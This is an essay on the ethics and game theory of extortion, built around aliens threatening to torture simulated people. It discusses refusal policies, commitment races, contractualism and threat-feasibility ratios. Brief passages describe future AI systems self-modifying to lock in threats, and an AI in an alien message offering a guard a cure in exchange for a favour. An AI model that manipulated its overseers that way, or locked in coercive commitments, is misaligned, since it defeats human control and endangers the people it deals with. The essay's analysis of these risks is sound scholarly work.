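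Some threateners would carry out the threat even if they knew in advance that nobody would pay. When someone says he will do something that would be worse for the listener, Parfit calls this a threat if it would also be worse for the speaker and a warning if it would not. A bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is giving a warning. It would rather have the house than an unpaid loan, so an owner who ignores the warning on principle will lose the house without deterring anything.

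An extortionist can also turn a threat into something close to a warning by making sure others are watching. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that members of the mafia might gain respect by carrying out threats, though it adds that the effect on a threatener's reputation is probably bad in most cases. If burning down one shop persuades twenty other shopkeepers to pay, the arsonist can profit even when he knows that the shop's owner will refuse. His gain still comes from people who pay, so he would lose it if all the shopkeepers adopted a policy of refusing, but the first one to refuse can't count on the others to do the same.

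### Committing first

A threatener can also make his own behaviour independent of what the target does. In the earlier example, the refuser is safe because the extortionist looks at her policy, sees no profit and goes away. But he might bind himself to carry out threats without checking her policy, so that she has to adapt to him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when two agents can inspect each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might leave the target alone because he foresees that she will refuse, but at first sight it is just as plausible that she will give in because she foresees that he will commit himself.

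Being good at prediction may even be a disadvantage. If the target can predict the threatener perfectly but he can't predict her, he can make a commitment that she is certain to see, but he may not see her commitment to refuse.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when everyone reasons like this. The post uses "consequentialists" to mean agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their options result from someone's past malice. It calls them "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and "cowards", because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. Each therefore gains by committing before learning what the other has committed to. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out their steering wheel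 wins. If both do so before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

An agent can commit "first" without committing earlier in time because, as Kokotajlo explains, what matters is which commitments it has learned about when it chooses. An agent can therefore gain by deliberately not finding out about others' commitments. The agents would do better as a group if they learned more about the world and each other before committing, but each does better by committing early, when it knows least.

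A commitment never to give in to bullies doesn't end the race, because the parties may disagree about what bullying is. In Kokotajlo's example, one agent thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The other applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Both rules are respectable, but they can give different answers. Suppose Ann and Bob have 100 dollars to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Ann can use all of it, but Bob has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of their maximum, which is about 67 for Ann and 33 for Bob. If Ann has sworn to punish anyone who offers her less than 67, and Bob has sworn to punish anyone who offers him less than 50, they will fight, and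 each will believe that the other is the extortionist.

Kokotajlo was worried about future AI systems, which might bind themselves by altering their own code and might be harder to retaliate against than people. He acknowledged that most people avoid such fights, partly because giving a bully your lunch money invites more bullying, and he wasn't certain that the problem was a big one. It is still a serious difficulty for the refusal reply, because refusing threats unconditionally is itself a commitment that can conflict with someone else's.

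One answer, which Yudkowsky proposed, is to give in only some of the time. Suppose two people have 10 dollars to divide and one insists on taking 6 when a fair share would be 5. The other can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the greedy player expects slightly less than the 5 dollars he would have got by being fair. The second player still gets 4 dollars most of the time. In one version of Chicken, a fair arrangement gives each driver 2, a driver who holds his course while the other swerves gets 5, and a crash gives each of them −100. A driver facing someone who has thrown out his steering wheel can swerve 97 per cent of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85, which is less than the 2 he would get from the fair arrangement.

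This works well in Chicken because a crash is terrible for the driver who made the commitment. It does much less for Fred, because preferences that are easy to thwart are the hardest to defend by giving in occasionally. The extortionist in the earlier comparison with Thud would profit if Fred paid more than one time in sixty, so Fred would have to refuse almost every demand, and he would lose the distant thing nearly as often as if he always refused.

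Critics also doubt that a threatener who has already committed will respond to these calculations. He may have committed because he expected most targets to pay, and he may refuse to reconsider for fear of losing his advantage, just as the target refuses for fear of losing hers. Targets do have some advantages, since they can help each other punish extortionists, and an agent who threatens everyone will waste resources and make enemies if many refuse. But nobody has shown that these advantages are large enough to end the race.

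More recent work tries to make the collisions less harmful without settling who should give way. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, considers two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If there is a delay before either can verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the parties' bargaining strategies that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two sides might make the same demands as before but agree to replace any war they would have fought with a lottery that gives each side the same odds of winning as the war would have given it.

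DiGiovanni warns that agents might not adopt such improvements, since they could lock in incompatible commitments first. It can also be hard to tell whether an improvement is available. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives efficient methods for some settings and proves that the problem is computationally hard in others. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that outside participants at a February workshop said the proposals needed more conceptual clarification. An improvement of this kind might make an executed threat less terrible for someone in Fred's position, but it is designed not to shift bargaining power, so he would still face the demand.

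### The people who suffer when a target refuses

The analysis so far counts the harm of an executed threat only as a loss to the target. But when the threat is to torture someone, most of the harm falls on the victim, who had no say in the target's policy. If extortionists keep their word, a payer's hostages are always released. A refuser avoids paying by accepting a risk on her hostages' behalf, since they suffer the full harm with probability 0.02 × 0.5, or one in a hundred.

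Refusal can still be better for the hostages if being threatened is bad in itself. Suppose that captivity alone is as bad as a loss of 4, even for hostages who are later released. A payer's potential hostage then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 4, or 2. A refuser's has an expected loss of 0.02 × 4 for captivity plus 1 for the risk of execution, or 1.08. Refusal is better for potential hostages whenever captivity is worse than a loss of about 2.1. The aliens are already torturing their trillion prisoners when they issue the ultimatum, so a policy that kept them from starting would prevent a great deal of suffering even if humanity would otherwise have surrendered quickly.

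But deterrence cannot justify refusing when refusal has no effect on anyone else's behaviour, so some philosophers have looked for other reasons to refuse. Johann Frick (2016) gave an example that isolates the question. Jones, a single man with no friends or dependents, comes to your door with a pistol and credibly threatens to kill himself unless you pay him 20 dollars. Frick was testing T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He argued that contractualism permits you to send Jones away, and that this is a fault in the theory, because it is wrong not to prevent something awful when doing so requires only a trivial sacrifice and nothing comparable is at stake.

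A reply published in 2024 argues that contractualism is right about Jones and that the case is a problem for utilitarianism, the view that we ought to do whatever produces the most welfare. It stipulates that Jones is rational, has no special need for the money and remains free to put the gun down. It holds that rational people have a special responsibility for their own interests, which others have to take over only if a person faces some burden or obstacle in looking after himself. Jones faces none, so the responsibility stays with him however much is at stake. But if he shoots himself and lies wounded on the doorstep, he can no longer help himself, and you must call an ambulance.

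The reply supports this by varying the demand. If your neighbour threatens to smash his own expensive new car unless you mow his lawn, a utilitarian seems to have to mow it, since the car is worth much more than an afternoon's work. If Jones threatens to kill himself unless you cut off your little finger under anaesthetic, a utilitarian seems to have to do that too. The natural utilitarian answer is that giving in would encourage more people like Jones, but the case can be a one-off, and even if there are many such people, giving in may still have the better outcome. If thirty people each refuse to give Jones 20 dollars and he then shoots himself, their refusals have saved 600 dollars in total but led to his death.

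This is a good defence of refusing Jones, but it doesn't extend to cases with hostages. The reply includes a second version in which Jones brings Smith to your door and threatens to kill him unless you pay, and its conclusion is that you ought to pay. Smith can't save himself, so it makes no difference that Jones controls the outcome and is to blame for it. Fred's simulated people are in Smith's position. So the case in this dispute most like the aliens' threat is one where even the critics of giving in think you have a duty to give in, at least when the price is small.

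Two older arguments do apply to third parties. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams objected to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. His best-known example is Jim, a traveller who arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty people. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim will shoot one. Williams thought Jim probably should accept, but that this was less obvious than utilitarians make it. If Jim refuses and the captain kills the twenty, saying only that Jim caused their deaths leaves out the captain's intentions and decisions.

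By the baseline test, the captain isn't an extortionist, because he already intended to shoot all twenty when Jim turned up. Williams's point seems stronger in cases of real extortion. The aliens torture people only to influence someone like Fred, so the suffering is part of their plan from the beginning. It would be strange to describe it as something Fred does by staying at home.

Alan Gewirth went further in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981). Terrorists threaten to destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth argued that Abrams must refuse, and that he would not be responsible for the deaths that followed. Gewirth's principle of the intervening action holds that a person is not morally responsible for a harm that follows from his conduct if someone else, who knows the circumstances, intentionally brings it about. Gewirth compared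 Abrams to Martin Luther King, whose critics blamed him for the riots and deaths that followed civil rights demonstrations. Gewirth thought the responsibility belonged to those who responded with violence.

Without a limit, the principle would excuse too much. It would clear someone who let Jones kill Smith rather than pay 20 dollars, since Jones knowingly and intentionally causes the death. Abrams's refusal seems right mainly because the terrorists demand something monstrous. When Jones demands only money, it is plausible that he is the murderer and that the person who refused to pay also did something wrong. The aliens' demand is closer to the terrorists' demand, since the aliens want humanity to kill ten billion of its own people.

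An impartial altruist, someone who wants everyone's life to go well and gives each equal weight, can accept most of this as an account of blame. Fred can agree that the aliens are entirely responsible for the torture. But he wanted the torture not to happen, and deciding whose fault it is doesn't make it less bad for the victims. Gewirth's principle may permit him to refuse if he also accepts that there are limits to what morality can require of him, but it doesn't give him a reason to think that things will go better if he refuses.

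A strict consequentialist can't use that permission and has to rely on the effects of refusing. As Parfit shows, an altruist may have good reason to become a threat-ignorer, because under consequentialism the best motives are those that would lead to the best outcomes if people had them. If someone threatens her anyway, refusing may be wrong by her own theory, because giving in would have had the better outcome. Parfit would call this blameless wrongdoing, since she is acting on a motive that it would have been wrong to lose.

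Impartiality also makes deterrence harder to justify when the demand is for money. The original calculation counted a payment of 10 as a loss of 10, but the extortionist gains what the target loses. The 2024 reply to Frick makes this point about Jones's 20 dollars. If the altruist counts everyone's gains equally, a payment may be no loss overall, in which case the payer's expected loss of 5 disappears while the hostage's risk remains. To justify refusing, she has to point to other considerations, such as the suffering of captivity, the better uses she had for the money or the harm the extortionist will do with it.

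The aliens want deaths rather than money, so Fred can count their whole demand as a loss, but it is still a smaller loss than the torture of a trillion people. If he is a strict consequentialist, his case for refusing depends on whether the aliens would have left a planet alone if they had known their demand would be refused.

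## The reply that the argument proves too much

An extortionist can exploit anything that a person cares about. If this makes it foolish to care about simulated people, it also seems to make it foolish to care about friends, health or anything else. Several readers of Freeman's story therefore thought that the extortion argument "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning would also establish conclusions that hardly anyone accepts. Their reply doesn't depend on how Fred responds to threats, so it would stand even if refusal policies never worked.

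### Four cases from the thread

One reader remarked that a rock has no problems, because it doesn't care about anything. Nobody can extort a rock, so if low exposure to extortion were all that mattered, everyone should want to be as indifferent as a rock. But safety is valuable to Thud only because he has other things to protect, such as his sleep and his career, and a rock has nothing to protect.

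The thread also includes the more general point that anyone who cares about something can sacrifice something else for it. *Against The Concept Of Telescopic Altruism*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, examines a similar complaint about people who care about foreigners. It discusses a study in which participants divided 100 "moral units" among possible recipients, so any units they gave to foreigners left fewer for their compatriots. The essay answers that units for a cousin likewise leave fewer for one's own child, yet most decent people treat both well. The study's rules create the conflict. A kidnapper can create a real conflict of this kind by demanding that a parent hand over their child's college fund to free a cousin, but it would be odd to conclude that the parent should never have been fond of the cousin.

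In another case, the aliens threaten to exterminate the people of China instead of the simulated people. Fred cares about this and Thud doesn't, so again only Fred has a problem. One reader enjoyed the scene in which Thud goes back to sleep, and compared him to a hero who saves the world. The scene is much harder to enjoy if he is ignoring a threat to more than a billion people on his own planet. Thud is equally immune to extortion in both versions, so anyone who admires him only in the first must be relying on a belief that simulated people matter less. The extortion argument was supposed to work without that belief.

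The case in which the aliens kidnap nine tenths of humanity also removes the simulations. The story's population is ten billion, so there are nine billion hostages and one billion people who would have to kill themselves. Thud can no longer be indifferent, since most of the people he knows are probably among the hostages. Caring only about flesh-and-blood humans, or only about people nearby, would therefore not have protected him from extortion.

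Somebody objected that this is a very different test, because losing nine tenths of the population would probably bring down nation states and the economy, giving the survivors selfish reasons to want the hostages back. The objector suggested that the aliens could instead breed physical humans on another world and torture them there. This removes the selfish reasons, but it also lets Thud ignore the threat, because the victims are strangers again. The amended version is better at showing that simulation isn't essential, but the original is the stronger example of how near concerns can be exploited.

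In the last case, a dying man can press a button that would earn him a dollar and kill a billion strangers. The case involves no extortionist, so it has no bearing on exposure to extortion. It counts against the idea that a concern is foolish if it doesn't benefit the person who has it.

The case becomes extortion if somebody else holds the button and demands a dollar for not pressing it. If the man pays, he is a dollar below his baseline. He might resent this, but he would hardly decide that caring about a billion people had been a mistake.

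### The answer from degrees

A defender of the extortion argument can accept all of this without concluding that we should be like a rock, which cares about nothing. Concerns vary in how much they expose a person to extortion and in how valuable they are, so a sensible person would give up only those that bring a lot of exposure for little benefit. Suppose that loving a child adds 1,000 to the value of a parent's life, that caring about pebble heaps adds 1 to the value of Fred's, and that each can expect to lose 5 to extortionists. The parent should keep the concern and Fred should drop his, although their exposure is equal.

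This is a good answer to the rock example, but it preserves concern for the child only because the parent gets so much from loving her. If the defender ranked concerns by exposure to extortion alone, concern for the child might be one of the first to be rejected, since most parents would pay an extortionist more for their child than for anything else. Counting only what a concern adds to its holder's life also gives the wrong result for the dying man, whose concern for the strangers adds nothing to his life.

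The answer also assumes that people can reduce one concern without affecting their others. *Against The Concept Of Telescopic Altruism* suggests that compassion for distant groups and compassion for nearby ones have the same source. If so, reducing one might weaken the other. Its evidence is thin, though. It notes that American Democrats tend to support both foreign aid and free school lunches, but concedes that this probably reflects their general beliefs about government.

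The defender still needs a way to tell which concerns are most exposed to extortion, and the heuristic uses distance as the measure. Whether distance is a good measure depends on how it affects the extortionist's chances of success.

### What an extortionist has to do

To profit from a concern, an extortionist normally has to do five things:

1. Control the thing that the target cares about, or be able to create the thing that the target wants not to exist.
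2. Reach the target with a demand.
3. Prove that he can do what he threatens.
4. Collect the payment.
5. Convince the target that he will stop once he has been paid.

He needs all five steps, so one very difficult step can protect the target even if the others are easy. If he has a 90 per cent chance of managing each step after managing the previous ones, he gets paid about 59 per cent of the time. If his chance at one step falls to 1 per cent, he gets paid about 0.66 per cent of the time. With the earlier demand of 60, his average takings fall from about 35 to about 0.4, which is less than the cost of 1, so the threat is no longer worth making.

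The heuristic also measures only how far the thing is from the person who cares about it, but the extortionist's prospects depend just as much on how far he is from the thing and from his target. The aliens who build pebble heaps on their home planet are close to the heaps and far from Fred. If the heaps were as far from everyone as they are from Fred, nobody could use them to extort him.

Distance from the target does usually make control easier, because owners and guardians find it harder to protect what they can't watch. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2011) models a seller who owns something, such as a rainforest, and a buyer who wants it preserved. The seller would profit from cutting the forest down, so he need not be an extortionist by the baseline test, but the buyer has the same difficulty guarding it from abroad. Harstad considers it realistic that a foreign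 buyer would have to spend more on protection than a local owner does.

Sending a demand over a long distance can take very few resources. In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) point out that hostile aliens would need fewer resources to send a malicious message than to send battleships. They add that if Earth received such a message repeatedly, perhaps even through amateurs, nobody could contain it. So a target can't count on ignoring the messenger. They nevertheless think the risk from alien messages is very small, and they encourage people to read any that arrive.

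Their most vivid example of a message that works on someone's feelings doesn't involve a distant concern. They imagine a message containing an artificial intelligence, which researchers run on an isolated computer. It offers a guard a cure for his daughter's cancer in return for a small favour. This is an offer, not a threat, but it shows that a sender light years away can exploit what someone loves most at home. Caring only about his family would not have made Fred any safer from it.

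Messages also take time, which becomes a serious obstacle at great distances. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the small group that contains the Milky Way, at about six million light years away. An extortionist there would wait at least twelve million years for an answer. The paper mainly examines how many messages a new colony could exchange with its home galaxy before the expansion of the universe made further contact impossible. The most remote colonies could never send a signal home. Slightly closer ones could send one but never receive the reply, and closer ones still could receive the reply but not answer it.

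An extortionist in the most remote colonies could therefore never make a demand. In the next group, he could make one but would never learn whether his target had given in. In the third group, he might receive the information he demanded, but he could never send back proof that he had kept his side of the bargain.

Proof is usually harder to supply from far away, whereas a kidnapper can put the child on the telephone. Hippke and Learned suggest that a message threatening to blow up the Sun could cause widespread panic whether or not it was true. But panic doesn't give the extortionist what they demanded, and anyone with a transmitter could send the same threat without proof.

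The effect on payment is mixed. According to the Independent Institute's review of Shortland's book on kidnapping, collecting a ransom and delivering the captive are dangerous for everyone involved. Captors also have to look after their captive while they find out how much the target can pay. An extortionist on another planet need not fear a police ambush, but he would have to wait a long time for a shipment of gold and might know very little about what his target could afford. He can avoid the delivery problem by demanding that the target do something at home, as the aliens do with their death camps, provided he can see whether the target has done it.

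Distance makes the last step harder too. When a kidnapper returns a child, the parents can lock their doors and hire a guard, so the ransom buys something that lasts. A payment for pebble heaps buys much less, because the aliens still have the planet and the pebbles. In Harstad's model, high costs of protecting something remotely favour renting over buying, and he concludes that people will tend to buy conservation at home and rent it abroad. An extortionist's target who can't take possession of the thing is also, in effect, renting it. She has less reason to pay the first time because she knows the demand will be repeated.

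The aliens' demand is especially bad in this respect. A reader asked why anyone should believe the torture would stop after humanity had killed itself. Nobody would be left to check, and the aliens would have nothing to gain from keeping their promise.

The table applies the five steps to several objects of concern. The far future has two rows because a threat from someone alive now works very differently from a threat from someone alive then.

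| Object of concern | Control | Reaching the target | Proof | Payment | Belief that the threat will stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child at home | Hard, because parents and police protect her | Easy | Easy | Possible but dangerous | Fairly easy if the child comes home |
| A stranger abroad | Varies with local protection | Easy | Harder, but video may be enough | Possible, often from a safer place | Harder, because the stranger stays within reach |
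| Pebble heaps on another planet | Easy for anyone who lives there | Possible but slow | Hard | Hard, unless the target can comply at home | Very hard |
| People in the far future, threatened now | Uncertain, because the harm must survive until then | Easy | Hard | As dangerous as other local crimes | Hard |
| People in the far future, threatened then | Easy for some of their contemporaries | Impossible | Impossible | Only through what earlier people leave behind | Impossible |
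| A region that can exchange no signals with the target | Easy for some who live there | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible in the ordinary way | Impossible |

The rows are rough, but the target's position doesn't get steadily worse with distance. An extorter can more easily control what the target cares about when it is out of the target's reach, but the steps that depend on communication become harder and eventually impossible. A stranger in a country with little policing may therefore be a better hostage than either a well-guarded child or a pebble heap near another star.

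### Threats against the far future

Suppose a man phones Fred and Thud and says he has buried canisters of poison that will leak into a river in 10,000 years. He says he will reveal where they are only if someone pays him. Fred cares about the people who will drink from the river, but Thud doesn't, so Thud hangs up.

The man has no trouble reaching Fred, but he can't be sure of doing the harm. The canisters may fail, the river may change course, or people may find the poison at some point in the next ten thousand years. He can prove that he owns a canister more easily than he can prove that it will leak on schedule. He also has to collect his money in the present, where the police can arrest him. His victims' distance in time doesn't protect him the way living on another planet protects the pebble-building aliens. Even if the man hands over a map, Fred can't be sure that he hasn't buried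 more poison elsewhere.

Some acts would affect the far future much more reliably. Someone who could kill everyone alive today could prevent all later generations from existing, without designing anything that lasts for 10,000 years. But this threat would also work on Thud, since he would be among the dead. Fred also cares about later generations, so he has more to lose and might agree to pay more, but the extortionist would still have a reason to threaten him if he stopped caring about them.

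Threats from future people face a different obstacle. Suppose a ruler in the year 3000 wants a monument and decides to torture his subjects if nobody built him one in the twenty-first century. He has complete control over them, and a monument built now might last long enough for him to enjoy it. But he can't send a demand into the past or negotiate its terms. People today could comply only if they guessed that he would exist and what he would want.

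By the time he rules, the past is also fixed. If there is no monument, torturing his subjects won't produce one, so an ordinary extortionist in his position would have no reason to do it. He might still do it if he believed that people in the past had predicted what sort of ruler he would be and had been influenced by that prediction. He could check the historical record to see whether they had obeyed, but they could never check what he did. The LessWrong encyclopaedia entry *acausal trade* gives agents separated in this way, with one in the other's future, as an example of parties who might try to cooperate without being able to interact.

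### Threats without causal contact

In the most extreme cases, no signal can pass in either direction, and modern cosmology suggests that regions this isolated may exist. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* describes a universe in which inflation, an extremely rapid expansion, leaves behind separate regions that each contain infinitely many galaxies and cannot affect one another. Even galaxies visible from Earth can be partly out of reach. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in photographs such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed the event horizon, the limit beyond which light emitted now will never reach Earth. Astronomers see these galaxies by light that left them long ago.

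An alien in a sealed-off region could build pebble heaps, but he couldn't send Fred a picture of them, so a threat could work only if each predicted the other. The alien would have to work out that someone like Fred exists, what Fred cares about, and whether he would give in. Fred would have to work out that someone like the alien exists, what he wants, and that he will ruin what Fred cares about only if he predicts a refusal. In acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation, two agents each do something for the other based on predictions like these. An acausal threat would use the same method to extort.

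The alien also needs an unusual motive. Fred can't send him anything, so the alien can only demand some change in Fred's region that he wants even though it will never affect him. An extortionist who cared only about his own life could gain nothing. So an acausal extortionist must care about distant outcomes himself, and in principle someone else could extort him in the same way.

Many people doubt that such threats work. *acausal trade* acknowledges that agents who can't interact can't rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. Its section on objections adds that such trade requires agents clever enough to predict each other. That condition is hard to meet in extortion, because the alien would prefer to convince Fred without carrying out the threat, and Fred can't observe whether the alien follows through. To have a reason to give in, Fred would need to understand the alien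 well enough to tell whether it really would carry out the threat, and no human can predict an unknown alien mind in that much detail.

Fred also doesn't know which demand to obey. For every alien who would punish him for refusing to build a monument, he can imagine another who would punish him for building it. Some motives may be more common than others, so these possibilities need not cancel out exactly. But Fred would need good evidence about alien motives before he had a reason to favour one demand over its opposite.

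Another reason extortion is harder to arrange in this way than trade is that the target has an incentive not to understand the extortionist, whereas two traders both benefit from understanding each other and so have a reason to make the effort. If Fred never works out what the alien would threaten, or works it out and would still do nothing, the alien gains nothing by threatening him.

Andrew Critch, who has proved some theorems about whether acausal trade is feasible, says in *acausal normalcy* that he doesn't believe it involves any powerful information hazards that survive clear reasoning. An information hazard is knowledge that can harm people, for example by making someone a target. He thinks one-to-one bargains matter less for decisions than a broader idea of what would be normal among many agents. His judgement is informed, but it doesn't prove that acausal threats are impossible,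 particularly between agents who predict far better than humans do. Someone who accepts acausal trade between such agents should also take the possibility of acausal threats between them seriously. But for a human being today, caring about a sealed-off region seems to bring almost no exposure to such threats.

### Distance without cheapness

If exposure to extortion is what makes a concern foolish, the distance heuristic is wrong about the most distant concerns, which are among the safest. It is more plausible over a middle range, where a thing can be too far away for its defenders to protect but close enough for an extortionist to send a demand, supply some proof and find out whether the target has complied.

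Even within that range, a preference's exposure to extortion depends much less on distance than on how easily someone can thwart it. Suppose a woman can't bear the thought of anyone burning a book. Her neighbour can buy a box of old paperbacks for a few dollars and threaten to burn them next door. Suppose she also wants a particular star to keep shining for another million years. The star is much farther away, but that preference is safe because nobody she is likely to meet can put the star out. Under the heuristic, she should still be more wary of her preference about the star than of the one about books.

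Freeman's aliens are more like the neighbour, since their victims are easy to create and close at hand. If the simulations had been running in a region that couldn't exchange signals with Earth, Fred would never have heard of them and Thud would have slept through the night.

The heuristic still supports a narrower warning about preferences that someone else can thwart demonstrably, and with little effort or loss, while staying in contact with the person who holds them. Distance can contribute to this by making a thing harder to guard, but one still has to find out how much effort or loss the threat would involve for the person making it.

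## The reply that exposure depends on how threats are priced

An extortionist deciding whether to make a threat has to compare what he could gain with what he would lose by carrying it out. His target has to compare what he would lose by giving in with what he would lose by refusing. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Tobias Baumann turns these comparisons into three ratios. He thinks extortion becomes infeasible if even one of them favours the target. If he is right, we can't tell much about whether caring about something is risky just from knowing that somebody could ruin it.

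### Three ratios

In his example, Alice and Bob each have 10,000 dollars, and every dollar matters equally to them. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but pressing it costs her 500 dollars. She threatens to press it unless he sends her 1,000 dollars.

Someone's welfare is *a* if the target gives in, *b* if nothing happens, and *c* if the threatener carries out the threat. The number 1 marks the threatener's welfare, and 2 marks the target's.

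- r1 = (a1 − b1) / (b1 − c1). This is what the threatener gains from being paid, divided by what he loses by carrying out the threat. For Alice it is 1,000/500, or 2.
- r2 = (b2 − a2) / (a2 − c2). This is what the target loses by paying, divided by the further loss if he refuses and the threatener follows through. For Bob it is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11.
- t = (b2 − c2) / (b1 − c1). This is the threat ratio, the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener. Here it is 10,000/500, or 20.

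The post's first formula for r1 starts with a stray minus sign, which would make the ratio negative, although the post correctly says it is always positive.

Baumann expects extortion to work well only if r1 is above 1, r2 is below 1 and t is above 1. These thresholds are heuristics that he doesn't derive, but simple algebra relates the first two to probabilities. If Alice always presses the button when Bob refuses, she gains on average as long as the chance that he pays is more than 1/(1 + r1), which is one half when r1 is 1 and one third in the example. Bob does better to pay if the chance that she would press the button is more than r2/(1 + r2), which is one half when r2 is 1 and one tenth in the example. So these two thresholds suit people who can predict each other no better than a coin toss. An extortionist who knows his target well could profit with r1 far below 1.

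The table shows how the ratios respond to changes in the example.

| Version of the example | r1 | r2 | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.11 | 20 |
| Pressing the button costs Alice 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Pressing the button costs Alice 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Alice demands 10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |
| Alice demands 9,000 | 18 | 9 | 20 |

A higher demand raises r1, which is good for Alice, but it also raises r2, which gives Bob more reason to refuse. Baumann suggests that Bob might well pay if she asked for only 10 dollars. But she would then risk 500 dollars to gain 10, so she would have to be more than 98 per cent sure that he would pay.

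The threat ratio, t, adds less than it seems to. When the payment is worth as much to Alice as it costs Bob, r1 is above 1 only if the demand exceeds the cost of pressing the button, and r2 is below 1 only if the demand is less than half the harm. Together, these conditions make the harm more than twice the cost, so t is already above 2. It is also the only one of the three ratios that compares one person's losses with another's. This works when both losses are in dollars, but we have no common unit for Fred's distress and an alien's electricity bill. Doubling the numbers on the scale used for Fred's distress would double t without changing the threat.

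### Counterthreats

*Factors of extortion scenarios* also considers a case in which Bob has a button that destroys 2,000 dollars of Alice's money and 1,000 dollars of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her 2,500 dollars in all and costs him 11,000 (the example lets him go into debt). This reduces r1 from 2 to 0.4 and t from 20 to 4.4. Alice now gains on average only if the chance that Bob will pay is more than 71 per cent.

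But Alice can respond by demanding more. If she demands 3,000 dollars, r1 is 1.2, r2 is 0.375 and t is still 4.4, so the threat passes all three tests again. If Bob's button would destroy less than 5,000 dollars of her money, some demand will still pass all three, so his counterthreat may only lead her to raise her price.

A counterthreat also has to be credible. Once Alice has ruined him, Bob would lose another 1,000 dollars by retaliating and get nothing back. Baumann thinks people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, which seems right. He also warns that preparing counterthreats can look just like preparing threats, and that using them can leave both sides much worse off.

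His real-world example is the Cold War, when neither superpower could sensibly have said "give us money or we drop a nuclear bomb on you". He says that r2 was small and t was large, both of which favoured the threat, but r1 was too small. He is surely right about r1, but it is less clear that t was large, since retaliation would have hurt the threatener about as much as the bomb would have hurt the target.

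Fred has no obvious counterthreat. Threatening to simulate and torture the aliens in return, as one reader suggested, would deter them only if they cared about simulated aliens, which would give them the same weakness as Fred. An extortionist with Thud's preferences would ignore the threat.

A target can also reduce r1 by having nothing the extortionist wants. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Bob has a PhD instead of money, and Alice's button would annul it and erase his memory of it. He would hate that, but she can't extort him because he can't hand the PhD over. Earth can't protect itself this way, since the aliens are demanding lives.

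### Pricing the aliens' ultimatum

Suppose Fred counts one simulated torture as equal to one death. Surrender leads to ten billion deaths, and refusal leads to the equivalent of a trillion. The further loss from refusing is 990 billion, so r2 is 10/990, or 1/99. With a thousand times as many copies, r2 would be about 1/100,000. Fred actually thinks the torture is much worse than death, so r2 is smaller still. Even if he counted each torture as only a thirtieth of a death, r2 would still be below one half.

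If copies cost the aliens nothing, they can make r2 as close to zero as they like. If each copy costs something, a bigger threat lowers r1 as well as r2, a trade-off that Baumann points out. Suppose each copy costs the aliens one hundred-billionth of what humanity's extermination is worth to them. A trillion copies would cost ten times what the aliens stand to gain, so r1 would be only 0.1. They would do better with 50 billion copies, which would make r1 equal to 2 and r2 equal to 1/4. If copies cost ten times as much, no number of them would pass both tests, because the aliens would need more than 20 billion to bring r2 below 1 and fewer than 10 billion to keep r1 above 1.

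The story doesn't say what humanity's extermination is worth to the aliens. If it is worth nothing, then r1 is zero and the aliens gain nothing by running the simulations, however little sunlight they use. One reader asked why aliens who cared so much about death camps didn't just simulate those. They may have a reason, such as wanting the planet, but Fred should want to know what it is. A demand that brings the extortionist no benefit suggests that he is bluffing, or that he has some other reason to hurt people and will go on doing so after Fred surrenders.

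### Competing extortionists

If one group of aliens can build these spheres, so can others. Baumann calls it a "threat auction" when several extortionists threaten the same person and each tries to outbid the others with a larger threat. The target can't satisfy all of them, so some are likely to carry out their threats. But Baumann tentatively thinks such auctions work badly for the extortionists, because the more of them there are, the more the target loses by giving in and the more attractive a policy of refusing becomes.

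Suppose Fred owns a painting worth 100 to him, and an extortionist who would burn it half the time if refused demands 10. Paying saves Fred an average loss of 50. Now suppose five such extortionists act independently. If Fred refuses them all, the painting has about a 3 per cent chance of surviving. Paying one of them raises this to about 6 per cent, so he spends 10 for an average gain of about 3. He could still gain by paying all five, but if there were ten, paying them all would cost as much as the painting is worth.

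Extortionists can also make incompatible demands. If a second group of aliens runs its own trillion simulations and demands that humanity stay alive, surrendering to the first group saves a trillion people but condemns another trillion. The two threats cancel out, and Fred still has a reason not to surrender, because surrendering would kill ten billion people.

Competition therefore makes paying less attractive, but it doesn't make Fred safe. The painting may still burn, and one of the groups will still torture a trillion people. He benefits only if extortionists expect many competitors and decide not to make threats.

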